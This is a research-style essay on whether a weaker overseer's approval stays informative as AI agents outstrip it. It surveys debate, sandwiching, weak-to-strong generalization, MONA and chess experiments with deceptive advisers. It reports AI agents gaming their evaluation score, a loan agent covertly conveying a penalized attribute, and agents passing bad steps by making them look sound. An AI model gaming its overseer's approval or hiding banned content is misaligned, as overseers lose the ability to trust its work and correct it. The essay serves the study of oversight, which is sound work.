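The evidence rules out any general threshold, whether in Elo points or as a ratio of model sizes, at which approval stops being informative. An overseer can fall below a ratio of 1 on questions that are too hard for it, as in the reasoning tests by Zhou and colleagues. Other tasks may have no threshold. Suppose the overseer starts 300 game points ahead and the agent's skill levels off after a gain of 200. The overseer then keeps a 100-point lead and wins 64% of games, however much more generally capable the agent becomes.

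A threshold can still exist for a particular combination of overseer, task, step size and agent. Locating it would require measuring true and false approval rates for agents of increasing ability, after training each agent against the overseer. Zhou and colleagues measured both rates across many agents but did not train them against the overseers. Engels and colleagues added an incentive to deceive, but they recorded wins and losses in their games without separating good steps from bad ones.

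Later experiments suggest that the way an overseer hears arguments can change the effect of the gap. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested models that judged answers to competitive programming problems. The debaters had 122 billion parameters, and the researchers compared a 35-billion-parameter judge with a 122-billion-parameter one. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The stronger judge scored 0.113 higher than the weaker one in consultancy, where the judge heard only one speaker, but their scores in debate differed by no more than 0.005.

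On this task, the capability gap hurt the judge's performance considerably when it heard only one side, but hardly at all when it heard both. More capable judges did not do better in debate here, whereas Engels and colleagues found that they did better on TruthfulQA. The two studies used different questions and measures, so this result does not refute theirs, but a slope fitted to one debate task may not hold for another.

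Human overseers may follow a different curve from AI ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as both the consultant and the debaters. The judges were people without expertise in the subject and language models ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.2. The consultant and debaters had no special access to the answers, so their advantage came from greater general capability, measured by standard benchmarks. Debate helped the people correct their judgements but did not help the weaker models do so. Engels and colleagues fitted their debate curves only to AI judges, so those curves may misplace the break-even gap for human overseers even if they are accurate for AI ones.

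## Do results from today's models carry over to superhuman agents?

To measure approval gaming, researchers have to know which steps were actually bad. A superhuman agent exceeds every person in the abilities that matter for its task, so often nobody would know. Researchers get around this by weakening the overseer instead of strengthening the agent. They give the agent work that someone can check, but have it judged by an overseer who can't check it well.

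### Two stand-ins for a superhuman agent

In most experiments so far, a weak language model judged a stronger one. These experiments are cheap and quick, and researchers can repeat them across many capability gaps. But a weak model may make different mistakes from a person, and an agent may find those mistakes easier or harder to exploit.

The other design, called sandwiching, places a model between non-experts, who oversee it, and experts, who know the right answers. For example, people without medical training might use a model to answer medical questions, and doctors would mark the results. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and others adopted it in 2022. The study in which trained models misled time-limited evaluators was similar, except that the people who set the right answers had more time rather than more expertise.

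Sandwiching uses real human judgement, but it requires an agent whose work experts can still grade. Both designs therefore cover only the lower part of the range of capability gaps, and any claim about superhuman agents is an extrapolation.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The best-known attempt to study this extension is an OpenAI project from 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how much a strong model can learn from a supervisor that is often wrong. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. A larger model, the student, then trained on those labels. A copy of the larger model trained on correct answers instead, to show how well the student could have done. The main measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

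$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the effect of widening the gap between them depended on the task.

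| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the gap was small | Fell |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

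The preference task is the closest to approval, and it had the worst results. It also showed a pattern like overoptimization. When the gap was wide, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell within the first pass through the training data, whereas it typically kept rising when the gap was small.

Other results were more encouraging. On the language benchmarks, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Training a series of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, helped on chess puzzles, barely helped on the language benchmarks, and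 didn't help on the preference task.

Burns and colleagues name two ways their setup differs from supervising superhuman models. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human writing, while the GPT-4 models had no comparable practice at predicting a small model's answers. Copying the supervisor's mistakes may therefore be easier when the supervisor is human, which would make a human simulator more likely than these results suggest.

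The other difference is in what the student has already learned. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text written by people who could do the tasks, so the supervisor only had to bring out knowledge that people had used in that text. No such text exists for superhuman work. As a partial test, the team had AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervise models that had learned from images without labels. The students still did much better than AlexNet, but the team warns that both differences could make its results too optimistic.

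The experiment also differs from approval gaming in that the supervisor labelled a fixed set of examples, so the student could not propose steps that the supervisor would overrate. It therefore measures what a strong model learns from mistakes it did not induce. Burns and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained this way would remain reliable if an agent then optimized against it.

### What later work added

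Later studies made weak supervision more effective in some settings but did not show that the improvements apply generally. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) also found that strong students learn their supervisors' errors. Removing wrong labels left a poorer set of questions, so the student did badly on hard ones. A method that improved both labels and questions recovered the whole gap for some models on mathematics problems. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues from theory that existing methods still fall well short of what is possible.

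*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student that is right 60% of the time could reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time. It suggests this is possible because the teacher and student know different things. If so, the size of the capability gap is only part of what matters, since two supervisors of equal ability could teach the same student different amounts.

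The largest improvement came from an automated search. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents look for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model under a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor. On a preference task, two of the human researchers recovered 23% of the gap after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about \$18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, but another successful one failed on programming. When the team tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

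The agents had help that a person overseeing a superhuman agent would lack. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and each time receive a score, based on the right answers, for how much of the gap they had recovered. They also gamed this score. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On the programming task, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were more often right. The researchers could recognize these shortcuts because they knew what the test was meant to measure.

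### Reasons to expect more gaming than the trend suggests

A steady trend over small gaps can end abruptly, as it did when only the larger motorway agents parked on the slip road. In a theoretical example from *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a strong model's ability to learn more than its weak supervisor knows appears in a distinct transition during initial training rather than growing smoothly. That transition is welcome, but it shows that the relation between a strong model and a weak supervisor can change suddenly.

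An experiment may also show little gaming because the agent rarely tried it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the agent sometimes produces. The MONA team later reported that in all of its experiments, training depended heavily on what the initial model tended to try. In early versions of the programming task, the model very rarely tried to hack its reward, and both MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning produced safe behaviour. Anyone who had seen only those versions might have concluded that ordinary training was safe on this task.

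A mistake in the loan experiment illustrates the same point. The team meant to penalize summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality, but in one run it accidentally rewarded them. The results were almost the same. The agent still avoided mentioning nationality and conveyed it in other ways. The team suspects that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality, so it rarely wrote the summaries that would have been rewarded.

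The effect of exploration can be sudden even if the agent's tendencies change gradually. Suppose a certain kind of bad step would win approval, and the agent tries it with probability $\varepsilon$ each time. The chance that it appears at least once in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

If an agent tries a step once in a million attempts, the step has a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 attempts. If a stronger agent tries it once in 100,000 attempts, the chance is 63%, and at once in 10,000 it is almost 100%. Researchers testing ever stronger agents could therefore see no gaming for a long time and then see it in nearly every run. Training may reinforce the step only after it has appeared more than once, which would delay this change but not prevent it.

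Lindner acknowledged to Filan that a superhuman system might find ways to make a bad strategy look good. But he argued that MONA gives it no incentive to do so, and that strategies it found by chance during exploration would probably look worse to people than a good plan. This argument holds for multi-step reward hacking but not within a single step, where a strategy earns approval by looking good.

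The same team separated incentives from exploration by starting training in the camera grid with an agent that already cheated. Training with MONA removed the cheating. A similar test for single-step gaming would start with an agent that could already get bad steps past its overseer. If approval rewarded those steps, training would probably preserve them.

Limited exploration could also help the overseer. If safety training makes a superhuman agent as reluctant to manipulate people as the loan agent was to mention nationality, the agent may seldom discover that manipulation is rewarded. But the loan agent found another way to convey nationality, so reluctance to behave in one way offers limited protection against other behaviours.

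### Refusing what the overseer does not understand

A weak overseer doesn't have to approve steps that it can't follow. Lindner expects people to mark down a step that looks odd for the task, even if they don't see what is wrong with it. Bowman describes a similar policy for debates in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. A judge who isn't fully satisfied gives both sides even odds, and Bowman accepts leaving many debates unresolved as long as the resolved ones are right.

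People sometimes behave this way without instructions. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), even beginners at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, did not follow an AI adviser blindly. The paper also notes that in research from other fields, explanations from AI systems sometimes improved people's decisions and sometimes led them to rely on wrong advice.

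Refusing steps it can't follow can make an overseer's approval much more informative, but it also means rejecting more good work. Suppose an overseer approves 90% of good steps and 60% of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. It then refuses everything it can't follow, and approves only 30% of good steps and 5% of bad ones. The ratio rises to 6, but the overseer now rejects 70% of good steps. Farquhar and colleagues accept this kind of loss, since a MONA agent will not learn excellent strategies that its overseer can't understand. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they consider the present dangers too limited to justify it.

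Refusal also fails if the agent learns to make bad steps easy to follow, because the overseer has no reason to refuse a step it wrongly thinks it understands. Approval stops being informative once the strict overseer approves 30% of bad steps, or the lenient one 90%. Strictness therefore helps only if making a bad step seem clear is much harder than making it seem impressive. That may not be true for strong agents, whose mistakes in the mathematics experiments of Zhou and colleagues tended to occur in consistent arguments.

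### The dispute over superhuman persuasion

There may be a limit to how persuadable humans are. If today's models are already near that limit, a wider capability gap would add little gaming by persuasion. People disagree about how soon AI systems will surpass humans at persuasion, partly because they have different skills in mind.

A forum user called aphyer played a deceptive adviser in the chess experiment *Deception Chess*. He found the role very difficult and suggested that humans may be specialized for it. If AI systems overtake people gradually, he thinks games of social deception could plausibly be among the last things they master.

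In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems changed opinions more than elite debaters did, which suggests the opposite. Byrnes's forecast also fits an earlier date, since he expects an agent trained on auditors' ratings to gradually learn to manipulate the auditors. Lindner's position is between these. He treats persuasive superhuman plans as possible and relies on removing the incentive to produce them.

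The debate results contradict any general claim that persuasion will come late, at least for text conversations with strangers. They don't refute aphyer's narrower claim, because his target knew that some of the advisers were lying, had hours to think, and could watch how their advice worked out. An overseer that knows the agent may be gaming its approval is in a similar position. But aphyer had only one game to learn what worked, while an agent in training might have thousands of attempts against the same overseer.

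The best evidence for a ceiling on persuasion is the diminishing effect of model size, but we can infer little from it about an agent that trains on one overseer's approval. Even a firm limit on persuasion wouldn't cap approval gaming. Suppose an overseer approves steps that it scores above 70, and no explanation can raise a score by more than 14 points. The agent can still win approval for any step that would have scored above 56 without an explanation. An agent that knows more about the task can find more bad steps that would score above 56, even if it is no more persuasive.

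### Games in which machines are already superhuman

In Go and chess, researchers can have a human judge a truly superhuman agent and still know which steps were good, which neither stand-in allows. Machines play both games better than any person, but the rules determine who won, and a strong program can score a single move more reliably than human experts can.

AlphaGo's Move 37 is the usual example of a superhuman step. Farquhar and colleagues say that no human overseer could have predicted how advantageous it was. An overseer rating the move in advance would probably have rejected it, and an agent trained on that rating would have learned not to play it. The move is therefore evidence that overseers approve few of the good steps a superhuman agent proposes, not that agents game approval.

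AlphaGo's designers could trust a baffling move because the reward in Go is exactly right. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the reward might be wrong, a baffling strategy could be either a good one that people have never found or a bad one that earns reward by mistake, and an overseer can't reliably tell which.

Experts can narrow the capability gap by studying the agent. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) gave four chess grandmasters puzzles based on ideas extracted from AlphaZero, a superhuman program. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 0% to 38% of the puzzles before studying the ideas, and in 42% to 58% afterwards. Each grandmaster saw only 36 or 48 puzzles, and some of the improvement may reflect differences in puzzle difficulty. The researchers had also selected ideas that could be taught, and AlphaZero had no incentive to hide anything. The result shows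 how much an overseer might learn from a cooperative agent, but it probably overstates what the overseer would learn from an agent that benefited from the overseer's ignorance.

### Chess players with deceptive advisers

A few amateur experiments have tested weaker chess players against advisers who wanted to mislead them. In *Deception Chess*, an experiment in which aphyer took part, a player named Alex had three stronger advisers, two of whom secretly wanted him to lose. Alex's rating was very roughly 800 to 900, and the strongest adviser's was about 1600. Under the standard formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score about 2% of the available game points. Alex played against a program that the organizer, who was also the honest adviser, estimated at 1200 to 1300.

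Alex won after about two and a half hours. He judged moves instead of trying to work out who was lying, and he avoided positions that seemed risky even when his advisers strongly recommended them. He said he recognized many good moves he would not have thought of, and found judging moves much easier than coming up with them. Both remarks support the case for a weaker overseer.

The details are less reassuring. At the end, Alex was 70% confident that aphyer, one of the deceivers, was the honest adviser. His caution also led him to reject the honest adviser's strong pawn move because it involved a sacrifice. When the honest adviser mistakenly recommended a queen move, aphyer tried to talk Alex out of it by inventing a danger to the queen that computer analysis later showed was real. The deceivers had also spent much of the game giving good advice to build trust, and aphyer thought he could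 have sabotaged Alex if the opponent had held on for another 15 moves.

In a second game, a near-beginner played with advisers rated about 1900 on a chess website, and lost. Afterwards he correctly identified both deceivers, although he had thought there was only one. In the decisive position, the honest adviser insisted that a capture was a terrible blunder, but the player was running out of time and made it anyway. The advisers had found it hard to discuss more than a move or two with him, so they argued from general principles, which made good advice harder to defend. This fits the expectation that a wider gap favours deception, but it is a single game, and the player sometimes misread the notation. The organizer ran no further games.

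*AI debate*, an online exercise from November 2023, had its author write the arguments for both an honest and a deceptive adviser. In the first position, three readers all chose the deceptive adviser's move. One of them was a stronger player than the author, so a capability gap can't explain that result. The author also conceded that the two moves were close in strength.

In the second position, one reader questioned both advisers at length and chose the deceptive one's move with about 75% confidence. A chess program rated the position at +2, a clear advantage, after the honest adviser's move and −2, a clear disadvantage, after the deceptive adviser's. The reader had also considered two moves of his own, both of which the program rated as equal, so he would have done better to refuse both advisers than to trust the wrong one. He concluded that he had been far too confident, and said he would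 never have found the flaw in a real game.

In a more systematic study without a capability gap, *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found over 20 games per condition that a single deceptive adviser worsens the play of a group of equally strong AI agents.

The human games are too few to estimate a rate, and they leave out much of what makes approval hard. A chess player sees the whole board and has a limited number of legal moves, while the overseer of a research plan may not know what the plan omits. Everyone agrees on the goal of chess, and players can often spot a bad move within a few turns. The players also heard from an honest adviser, so their task was more like judging a debate than like ordinary approval. None of the human deceivers had trained against the person they were trying to fool.

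### Measurements that would make extrapolation safer

No experiment so far has trained agents against human overseers across several sizes of capability gap. Burns and colleagues propose parts of such an experiment. One is to have eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest available models, to check that results with human and machine supervisors agree. Another is to optimize against a reward model that learned from weak supervision.

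A combined design could have the same people judge steps from perhaps five agents of increasing ability. The researchers would measure both approval rates for each agent before and after training it on these people's approval. Some agents should start with examples of successful gaming, so that a low rate can't just mean the agent never tried it. The researchers should also use the results from the other four agents to predict the result for the most capable one before measuring it. A failed prediction would be direct evidence that trends in approval gaming don't extend even to the next agent in the series.

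Such a study would take a lot of human work but is feasible. Researchers need about 290 bad steps in each condition to tell a false approval rate of 20% from one of 30% by the usual statistical standards. Testing five agents before and after training would therefore require about 2,900 judgements of bad steps and a similar number of good ones. At ten minutes each, that is nearly a thousand hours, not counting the ratings needed for training. Differences between overseers would increase the number of judgements needed.

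Chess could provide the widest capability gaps in such a design, because chess programs range from beginner level to far beyond any human, and a still stronger program could grade every move. An agent could learn from club players' approval to recommend and explain moves. Tasks such as programming or medicine would have to cover the smaller gaps, where experts can still identify bad steps.
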